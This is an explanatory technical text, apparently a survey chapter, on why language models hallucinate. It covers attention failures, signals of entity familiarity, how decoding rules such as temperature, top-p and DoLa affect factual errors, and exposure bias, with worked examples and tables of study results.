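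output = Σᵢ aᵢ × vᵢ

Suppose a prompt reads "Ilse Varnholt studied in Graz. Her sister Elsa studied in Linz. Ilse studied in". For simplicity, assume that only one attention head matters and that it attends only to the two cities. With an attention weight of 1, each city's value vector would add 3 points to the score of that city's name. Before the softmax, the match between the query and the key at "Graz" is 2. The table shows what happens if the match at "Linz" is 1, and if it rises to 2.5 because the model's vectors for the two sisters are too similar.

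| Match with "Linz" | Weight on "Graz" | Weight on "Linz" | Probability of "Graz" | Probability of "Linz" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The prompt contains the right city in both cases, and the value vectors are the same. Only the weights have changed, and the model now favors the wrong sister's city.

Attention can also be spread across too many tokens. Suppose the relevant token has a match of 5 and every irrelevant token has a match of 0. The relevant token then gets 94% of the attention when there are 10 irrelevant tokens, 60% when there are 100 and 13% when there are 1,000. A model can counter this by learning larger differences between matches, but for any fixed limit on the size of its weights, a long enough text will dilute its attention.

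### Attention glitches

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested attention on a task that requires remembering a single bit. Each sequence is a series of instructions, each paired with a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" has no effect, and "read" must be followed by the last stored bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the only correct continuation is 0. Every training sequence followed this rule, so the data contained no errors.

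The researchers trained transformers on sequences of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". They then tested the models on sequences with 98% or 10% "ignore" instructions, which are possible but very rare in the training data. A two-layer transformer can in principle solve the task perfectly, but the trained models, including a standard one with six layers and 19 million parameters, made occasional errors on both kinds of sequence. The researchers call these errors "attention glitches". An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory as it reads, needed only a twentieth of the training data to make no errors in any of 100 training runs.

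Long sequences of "ignore" instructions can dilute attention, but dilution does not explain the errors on sequences with few such instructions. When the researchers trained models to concentrate their attention on fewer positions, errors fell about tenfold. The remaining errors included cases where a model attended strongly to the wrong "write" instruction.

Adding the rare kinds of sequences to the training data worked much better than any change to the transformer. The researchers found no errors in 6 of the 25 runs with the added data. The glitches therefore depend on gaps in the training data as well as on the architecture, but the LSTM did not need those gaps filled to avoid them. Because the researchers controlled both the data and the architecture, these results are good causal evidence about the toy task.

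The experiment is much weaker evidence about chatbots. Liu and colleagues found that language models with around 10 billion parameters could do the task when it was written out in words, but made rare errors, which became more likely as the sequences grew longer. They only hypothesize that attention glitches cause some of the cases where ordinary language models make reasoning errors or contradict the source. Brunello's survey connects the glitches to hallucination in long texts more directly, but it relies on the same experiment.

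### Neglect of a supplied document

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of attention failure in ordinary text. They had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from documents that contained the answers. GPT-4o rated only 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct, and its ratings matched human ratings in 97% of a small sample. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

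For each attention head, the researchers calculated a "lookback ratio". Let A_source be the average attention weight per token of the supplied text, and A_new the average weight per token of the answer so far. Then

lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_new)

Suppose 100 source tokens share 60% of a head's attention and 20 answer tokens share the other 40%. The averages per token are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.02), or about 0.23. The ratio is below 0.5 even though the source gets most of the attention, because the average answer token gets more than three times as much as the average source token.

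A simple classifier then used the ratios of all 1,024 heads to predict whether a passage was hallucinated. Its score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random faithful passage above a random hallucinated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After training on question answering, the classifier scored 0.85 on summaries when the researchers marked the passages in advance, but only 0.66 when it had to judge every stretch of eight tokens.

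For some heads, more attention to the source went with fewer hallucinations, but for others, more attention to the answer did. A classifier that used only one group of heads did worse than one that used both. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second group may keep the answer consistent with itself. The simple explanation that models hallucinate because they attend too little to the source does not quite fit these results.

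The researchers also used the classifier to guide text generation. The model wrote eight candidates for each eight-token stretch, and the program kept the one with the best lookback score. On another set of 1,000 news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. One error it prevented was a sum of $100 million that did not appear in the source article.

This improvement does not prove that attention caused the errors, because the method selects between finished candidates and never changes the attention weights. A separate program that only compared the candidates' text with the source raised the share to 59.0%. A more direct test, which the researchers suggest as future work, would change the attention and see whether the hallucination disappears.

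### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A document in the prompt can also contradict what the model learned in training. Suppose a user pastes in a news story about the sale of Beats Music to an invented company, Norvane, and asks who owns it now. Attention to the story raises the score of "Norvane", while the facts that the model adds to the name "Beats Music" raise the score of "Apple". If the story adds 3 points to "Norvane" and the weights add 4 to "Apple", "Apple" gets 73% of the probability shared by the two, so the model is more likely to answer "Apple" even though the correct answer is in the story.

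Ji and colleagues called this a preference for parametric knowledge. It is easy to confuse with neglect of the source, because the model might also answer "Apple" if it had hardly attended to the story. To separate the two, researchers need documents that contradict facts the model has learned. Chuang and colleagues describe work by Adi Simhi and others (2024) that does this with DisentQA, a dataset built around such conflicts. The work distinguishes "closed-book" hallucinations, where the model must rely on its weights, from "open-book" ones, where the prompt supplies the knowledge.

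Chuang and colleagues studied answers that a model wrote from ordinary documents, because models also depart from a source when it doesn't conflict with their weights. Their results therefore do not show how many of the errors came from the weights overriding the text. When text and weights agree, recent models seem to make few errors. In Hu and colleagues' test on pairs of scientists, supplying both profiles brought every model's error rate below 4%.

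### What a model cannot represent

Some models would make errors no matter how much clean text they trained on, because no setting of their weights gives the right probabilities. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model and two prompts, each an unfinished sentence about someone who loses control. One prompt begins with "She" and the other with "He", but the rest is identical and ends with "out of".

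The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". But a trigram model predicts from only the last two words, "out of", so it must make the same prediction for both prompts. If it gives "her mind" a probability of q and "his mind" a probability of 1 − q, its error rate is 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, which averages to 1/2 for any q.

This is a special case of their link between writing and classifying. For questions with one right answer among at least C choices,

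err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest error rate that any model in the family can reach as a classifier of valid and invalid answers. Here C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the error rate is at least 1/2. A transformer escapes this particular limit because its attention can reach back to "She" or "He".

Tokenization also makes spelling harder for transformers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. Other models from the spring of 2025 gave answers as high as 7. The prompt contains every letter, but the model receives tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and the vector for "EEP" need not encode its letters.

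DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, got the count right by listing the letters one at a time. Each letter then became its own token, which later steps could attend to. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 is a poorer model for this task. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tokenization, because the models differ in their training and in whether they reason first. But it shows that an error can come from how a model processes text rather than from a missing fact.

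### Familiar names and the decision to answer

A model can abstain at the right time only if a signal inside the network indicates that a fact is missing. Researchers have found signals that partly do this.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into a small number of meaningful directions. Some directions were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. The movie title "12 Angry Men" activated a "known" direction, and the made-up title "20 Angry Men" activated an "unknown" one.

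To test whether these directions affect behavior, the researchers changed them in the chat version of the model and asked it 100 questions about unknown subjects:

- Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question.
- Removing that direction from the weights made refusals much rarer.
- Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. The model had refused to answer a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, and now made up an answer.

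The same directions changed how facts move through the layers. The "unknown" direction reduced later heads' attention to the name, even for famous subjects, and the "known" direction increased it. So a model that wrongly registers a name as unfamiliar could fail to retrieve a fact it has stored.

These tests are causal, but they used an unusually strong intervention. The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's own vectors at that point, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction in a chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 0.73). They did not intervene on that direction, so the result shows only that it predicts errors.

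*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The paper approximates the model's feed-forward networks with 30 million "features", units that often stand for a recognizable concept, and maps how these affect each other. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model toward an apology. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to reply.

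The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and apologized when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. The mechanism failed when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, those features were inactive and the model declined to answer.

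The researchers then changed the features and looked at the answers.

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthened "known answer" features | Named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | Weakened "known answer" features | Sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Strengthened "unknown name" features | Did not refuse |
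| Josh Batson | Strengthened "known answer" features | Hallucinated |
| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly weakened "known answer" features | Refused |

The last row is the best evidence that this mechanism contributes to natural hallucinations, because the researchers reversed a hallucination they had not provoked. But it is a single example, and the result in the third row was not what they expected. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It takes the model's attention weights as given, so it cannot explain errors in attention.

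Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that such misfires can occur when the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example shows that they can also occur when the model has learned more than the name. The model chose a famous paper from his field, so it had apparently learned something about him, but not the fact the question asked for. Whether the model recognizes a person is a poor guide to whether it has learned a particular fact about them, because the training text may mention a famous person thousands of times and that fact only once.

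### When knowledge changes and self-judgment does not

A model that judges its own knowledge well may stop doing so after further training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking models to say "yes" or "no" to whether they could answer a question. The paper calls a wrong "yes" an illusion and a wrong "no" an omission.

To locate this judgment, they corrupted the model's vectors for the subject of a question, then restored the original vectors one layer at a time until the yes-or-no judgment recovered. In Qwen2.5 models of various sizes, restoring the vectors had the strongest effect about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier research had placed factual recall about one-third of the way through. This order fits the idea that the model first retrieves what it can and then judges the result, but the two locations come from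 different studies. Restoring a layer also shows only that its contents affect the judgment, not that recall and judgment are separate.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly, but six gave yes-or-no judgments that were worse at separating questions they could answer from those they could not. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. Some models made more omissions, while larger Qwen models shifted toward illusions. Fine-tuning is the likely cause of these changes, since the researchers compared the same models before and after it.

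Further training on the judgment itself raised the AUROC above its level before the update in all seven models. Qwen2.5-3B's rose to 0.79, and the model kept nearly all of its gain in accuracy. Fu and colleagues then developed a method that trains the judgment on several versions of a model saved during training, so that the judgment follows changes in the model's knowledge instead of reflecting only one version.

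The researchers also asked Qwen2.5-7B whether it could solve a math problem at successive points in its own written solution. Its judgments moved closer to a firm "yes" or "no" as the solution grew longer. The researchers compared these judgments with the model's final "yes" or "no", not with whether the solution was right, so the experiment doesn't show that the judgments became more accurate.

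## How the choice of each token adds errors

A model can write a wrong token even when it gives the right one the highest probability, because the network only produces probabilities and a separate rule picks the token. Ji and colleagues included errors from this rule in "erroneous decoding".

### Rules for picking a token

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step:

next token = argmax P(w | prefix)

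Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, does not always produce the most likely text. Suppose a model continues "She was born in" with "New" at a probability of 0.5 and "Boston" at 0.4. After "New", it gives "York" a probability of 0.4, "Orleans" 0.3 and "Jersey" 0.3. Greedy decoding writes "New York", which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, although "Boston" has a probability of 0.40.

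Beam search looks for the text with the highest total probability:

text = argmax [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

Because there are far too many possible texts to check, beam search keeps only the b most likely partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps the b most likely. With b = 2, it would find "Boston".

Sampling instead draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Developers usually adjust the distribution first. One adjustment is the temperature T, which divides every token's score u before the softmax:

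P_T(w) = exp(u_w / T) / Σᵥ exp(u_v / T)

Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one moves probability toward the most likely tokens. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Another adjustment cuts off the unlikely tokens. The program keeps a set S of likely tokens, gives all others a probability of 0, and rescales the rest:

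P′(w) = P(w) / Σ P(v), summing over every v in S

In top-k sampling, S contains the k most likely tokens. In top-p sampling, S is the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling as "nucleus sampling" and argued that no single k suits every prefix, because sometimes hundreds of words would fit and sometimes only one.

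"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes incoherent samples to the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability. If these tokens together have a probability of 1% at each step, sampling without a cutoff will pick at least one of them in 87% of 200-token passages.

### One birth year under different rules

Suppose the prefix is "Ilse Varnholt was born in" and the model gives the true year, 1931, a probability of 0.40. Five wrong years have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. Greedy decoding always writes 1931. Sampling at a temperature of 1 writes a wrong year 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 1931 gets 0.16/0.245, or 65%, and the error rate is about 35%.

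Now swap the first two probabilities, so that a wrong year has 0.40 and 1931 has 0.20. Greedy decoding is now wrong every time.

The last column of the table averages over many questions with these six probabilities, assuming the model is calibrated. The most likely year is then right for 40% of them, the second most likely for 20%, and so on.

| Rule | Errors if the true year is likeliest | Errors if it is second likeliest | Average errors if the model is calibrated |
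|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 35% | 84% | 68% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 80% | 76% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 58% | 79% | 74% |

In the first case, random sampling causes every error, because greedy decoding makes none with the same distribution. In the second, the error comes from the distribution itself, which ranks a false year first, so greedy decoding chooses it. Random sampling does slightly better in this case because it sometimes chooses the true year.

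In the calibrated average, greedy decoding is wrong 60% of the time because the model lacks the information. Sampling at a temperature of 1 raises the error rate by about 16 percentage points. No rule for picking among these six years can do better on average than greedy decoding, or produce an "I don't know" to which the model gives no probability. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) similarly argues that, in industrial uses, a low temperature makes answers more repeatable but cannot fix missing or incorrect associations in the weights.

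A probability cutoff cannot remove a false token without also removing any true token that has a lower probability. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below some probability can guarantee that every sampled token is a possible continuation in the true distribution of text. The cutoff must exceed any probability that the model wrongly gives to an impossible token. If a false year has a probability of 0.40 and the true year has 0.20, such a cutoff would remove both.

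### Early evidence that sampling reduces accuracy

Ji and colleagues cited an experiment on dialogue when they wrote that more varied text goes with more hallucination. In that experiment, reported in *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 to reply in conversations using facts from a database. They collected 300 replies for each decoding rule, and three people judged each reply. In one conversation about Roald Dahl, the model added that he wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells.

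| Rule | Replies with a hallucination | Faithful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21% | 69% |
| Beam search | 26% | 68% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 32% | 65% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 33% | 60% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40% | 55% |

The remaining replies were generic, such as "I don't know about that." Top-k sampling nearly doubled the hallucination rate of greedy decoding. With 300 replies per rule, the small difference between the two top-p settings could easily be due to chance. The training data explains part of greedy decoding's hallucination rate, because nearly 55% of the human-written replies in that data mentioned people or things that neither the conversation nor the supplied facts supported.

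In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Each model continued a sentence, and a program counted the share of names and other specific items in the output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. When the opening sentence was true, this error rate was 33.3% for the largest model with top-p sampling (p = 0.9) and 20.9% with greedy decoding. For the smallest model, the rates were 63.7% and 48.6%. Larger models made fewer errors with both methods, but sampling raised the error rate by 12 to 15 percentage points at every size.

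The measure is rough because a name can be correct without appearing in the article. Text from greedy decoding also often repeated itself in loops, which may have left fewer opportunities for new names to appear.

Lee and colleagues reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow a full stop, but few words can truthfully complete "Samuel Witwer's father is". Their "factual-nucleus sampling" therefore lowers p with each token of a sentence and resets it at the next full stop:

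pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p falls, and ω is its lower limit. If p starts at 0.9, with λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, it falls to about 0.35 by the tenth token and stays at 0.3 from the twelfth on. The table shows the results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Rule | Error rate for names | Texts ending in repetition | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
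| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

The method removed most of the errors that sampling had added, but it made the text somewhat less varied. It could not remove errors that occur even with greedy decoding. For example, the largest model with greedy decoding credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar fiction, instead of Nicholas Sparks.

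Changing the model's probabilities through further training reduced errors more than changing the sampling rule. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model further on Wikipedia, adding the article's title to each sentence and calculating the loss only on the sentence's second half. With ordinary top-p sampling, its error rate fell from 33.3% to 18.3%. Factual-nucleus sampling then reduced it to 14.5%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, further training on Wikipedia without the added titles and the change to the loss made almost no difference.

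### Repetition instead of falsehood

Even if greedy decoding is more accurate, developers use sampling partly because always choosing likely tokens can trap a model in a loop. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts by up to 200 tokens and counted how often the output ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Rule | Texts ending in repetition |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% |
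| Beam search, b = 16 | 28.94% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

The model gave human text an average probability per token (a geometric mean) of about 0.08, compared with 0.67 for its own greedy text. People do not always write the most predictable word, so searching for the most probable text produces text unlike human writing. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next repetition more likely.

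*Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (Guan and Huang, 2023) traced the loops to training. Early in training, a small GPT-2 model predicted a token already in the text about 90% of the time, and it learned other patterns only later. After training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the model fell into loops in 60% of its greedy outputs, compared with 2% after training on text in which nearby sentences shared almost no tokens. Greedy decoding thus outputs repetition that the model has learned, much as it outputs a wrong year that the model ranks first. Sampling breaks the loop by chance, but it doesn't make the model any better at using the earlier text.

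A model that avoids repeating itself may write something false instead. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models 95 requests for lists, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have only five colors, so after listing them, a model can repeat a color or invent one. As the researchers raised the temperature for Pythia-12B, it repeated itself less and hallucinated more. It also listed fewer correct facts, because sampling often skips a fact whose first token has a probability of only 0.51, while greedy decoding always picks that token. The same trend appeared in other models and with top-p sampling.

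These prompts required more facts than exist, so a model that followed the instruction and did not repeat itself had to write something false. The experiment therefore exaggerates how much sampling would increase hallucination in ordinary use. But it shows that less repetition does not necessarily mean that the model has learned more facts. Readers also notice a repeated color more easily than an invented one.

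### Temperature and accuracy in newer models

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell in every model tested as the temperature rose. Small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less. The test included only questions that each model had first answered correctly, so randomness could only do harm, as in the first case of the birth-year example. It left out questions on which a higher temperature might have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

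Tests without this selection found much smaller effects. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered from a supplied text at four temperatures from 0 to 1, and most models' scores varied by no more than about 0.02. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older model, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47. A likely reason is that newer models often put nearly all the probability on one answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.99, sampling at a temperature of 1 picks a different one about once in a hundred tries.

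The largest of these tests is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026). Thirty-five open models answered questions about documents that a program had generated from a database, so every correct answer was known. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. For six models in the shortest version of the test, changing the temperature moved overall accuracy by only 1.3 to 3.6 points, whereas accuracy varied by 72 points across all the models.

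When questions were about people or details that were not in the documents, most models made up answers less often at higher temperatures. This fits the second case in the birth-year example. Suppose a model gives a made-up answer a probability of 0.6 and "not in the documents" 0.4. Greedy decoding makes up an answer every time, while sampling does so 60% of the time. If the two probabilities were reversed, sampling would increase the errors. Roig did not test this explanation. Endless loops were up to 48 times as common at a temperature of 0 as at 1, so repetition is still a problem in models much newer than GPT-2.

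### DoLa: comparing layers before choosing

Other decoding methods try to correct the ranking of possible next tokens. The best known is *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers". It builds on the observation that the right answer may gain probability in later layers, while a plausible wrong answer is already likely in early ones.

At each step, DoLa does the following:

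1. It converts the vectors from several earlier layers into next-token distributions, as if each were the last layer.
2. It picks the earlier layer M whose distribution differs most from that of the final layer N. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.
3. It discards every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the highest one.
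4. It scores each remaining token by how much its probability has grown, and a softmax turns the scores into new probabilities.

The score is

score(w) = log [q_N(w) / q_M(w)]

where q_N and q_M are the two layers' distributions. Take the capital of Washington State, with invented numbers. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.45 in both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.30. Greedy decoding would write "Seattle". Under DoLa, "Seattle" has a ratio of 1 and "Olympia" a ratio of 6, so "Olympia" gets 6/7 of the probability the two share. The third step is needed because an absurd token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100.

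Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models from 2023. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points. In another test, it raised accuracy at choosing the factual ending for a passage by up to 4 points. DoLa needs no further training and slowed the models by only 1% to 8%.

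The TruthfulQA result overstates how much hallucination fell. With DoLa, the combined score of the model with 33 billion parameters rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The share of "I have no comment" replies fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, and the model produced more useful answers but also more false ones. For example, its answer to a question about the effects of red shoes changed from "I have no comment" to a false statement that they make it harder to hide.

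*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested DoLa on ten models and corrected the scoring of the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because the original experiment had left out the final softmax. The table shows the share of probability that some of the models gave to true answers.

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, original scoring | 0.41 | 0.64 |
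| LLaMA 7B, corrected scoring | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

DoLa helped the first LLaMA model and Pythia, but it did little or nothing for most of the others and made the Qwen models worse. Even Pythia's accuracy on the passage test fell, from 51% to 48%. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa's assumption is wrong for many models. In the four models they examined layer by layer, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. If "Seattle" rises from 0.01 to 0.45 while "Olympia" rises from 0.01 to 0.30, their ratios are 45 and 30, and DoLa still picks "Seattle".

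DoLa may not help small models. In GPT-2 Medium, it cut accuracy on the news part of the passage test from 41% to 22%, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to layers that differ too little in what they store. They also found that DoLa sometimes made models repeat themselves in long answers, so they added a penalty for repetition. DoLa uses only what is already in the weights, so it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

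Later methods change when or where the comparison takes place. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) compares layers only for some tokens, because doing so at every step can disrupt easy predictions in long answers. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the single comparison layer with a measure of how each token's probability grows across layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose the layer, and reports results on the passage test similar to DoLa's or in some cases better.

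## The gap between training text and the model's own text

Whichever rule picks a token, the model has to continue from it, even if it is wrong. During training, the model instead predicts each token from the true preceding text. Many researchers have blamed this mismatch, called exposure bias, for repetition, incoherence and hallucination in long outputs, but they disagree about how much harm it does.

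### A formal definition

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, compare the model with an "oracle", an ideal writer that gives the right next-token distribution o after any prefix. The model's error at a prefix s is

ℓ(s) = Σ o(w | s) × log [o(w | s) / p̂(w | s)], summing over all tokens w

This is zero if the model's distribution p̂ matches the oracle's. Training and use add up the same error over different prefixes. If E stands for the average and a text has T tokens, then

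L_train = Σₜ E[ℓ(sₜ)], with each prefix sₜ taken from true text

L_use = Σₜ E[ℓ(sₜ)], with each prefix sₜ written by the model

Exposure bias does harm if L_use is larger than L_train. A toy example from *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen. Every text consists of two letters, each A or B, and all four combinations are equally common. The model starts with A 90% of the time. When it predicts the second letter, it misplaces 0.4 of the probability after A and none after B. Half of the true texts start with A, so the model's average error on true prefixes (L_train) is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Its average error on its own prefixes (L_use) is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is 1.8 times as large.

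Error-free data makes the oracle harder to define. No true text contains the words "Ilse Varnholt was born on 3", so the training text does not determine what should come next. An ideal writer might correct the date or just add a month. In practice, researchers use another language model as the oracle.

### Errors that are independent

A popular argument about long outputs does not involve exposure bias at all. Suppose each token has a probability e of being wrong, whatever came before. Each further token multiplies the chance of an error-free text by 1 − e, so the chance that all n tokens are right is

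(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that every token is correct is 50% for a text of about 69 tokens, 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000 tokens. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used this argument against models that write token by token.

The argument assumes that accuracy is the same at every token and that an answer can't recover from a single wrong one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that only a few tokens decide whether an answer is right. If an answer of 100 tokens has five decisive ones, the formula gives a 0.99⁵, or 95%, chance that the answer is correct. However, a biography with a date in every sentence has more decisive tokens the longer it gets. Average accuracy is also a poor estimate of accuracy on these tokens, because names and dates are harder to predict than commas.

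Small errors inside the network may not accumulate either. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that models can be perfectly accurate on simple tasks because they output a discrete token at each step, so a slightly wrong vector that still produces the right token doesn't change the text.

### Errors that cause more errors

With exposure bias, accuracy may instead fall after a mistake. The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. For example, a self-driving car may learn from recordings of a good driver. If it drifts toward the edge of the road, it reaches a situation the recordings do not cover, and it may drift further. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is a form of imitation learning in which prefixes are the situations and tokens are the actions.

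Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as its prefix is true. The expected number of wrong steps out of T has an upper bound:

1. Until its first mistake, the model has a true prefix. The probability that its first mistake falls on any particular step is therefore at most ε.
2. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is at most tε.
3. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The probability that step t is wrong is then at most tε.
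4. Adding this up from step 1 to step T gives ε × T(T + 1)/2, which is of the order of εT².

If mistakes don't affect later steps, the expected number is only εT. The table compares the two cases for an error rate of 0.1%. The last column uses exact probabilities, which are slightly lower than the bound for short texts and much lower for long ones.

| Steps | Expected wrong steps if mistakes are independent | Expected wrong steps if the first mistake ruins the rest |
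|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) attributes the quadratic bound to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that the worst case can occur in a problem with only three states. The paper also describes a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts for itself and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The loss is then of the order of μεT, where μ is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards.

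A misspelled word has a small μ, because a good writer could continue as if it were spelled correctly. A wrong first step in a proof could have a μ close to T if the writer cannot go back and correct it. How fast errors grow therefore depends on whether recovery is possible and whether the model has learned to recover.

### Measured growth in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues measured the growth in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. For the oracle, they used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model continued 20,000 article openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. The researchers then calculated the share of extra error that came from the model's own prefixes:

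excess error = (L_use − L_train) / L_train

| Rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, b = 5 | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% |
| Temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

The excess grew almost in proportion to the length of the text, so the total error grew faster than the length. The decoding rule does not change the model's error on true prefixes, so the differences between the rows must come from the prefixes the model wrote.

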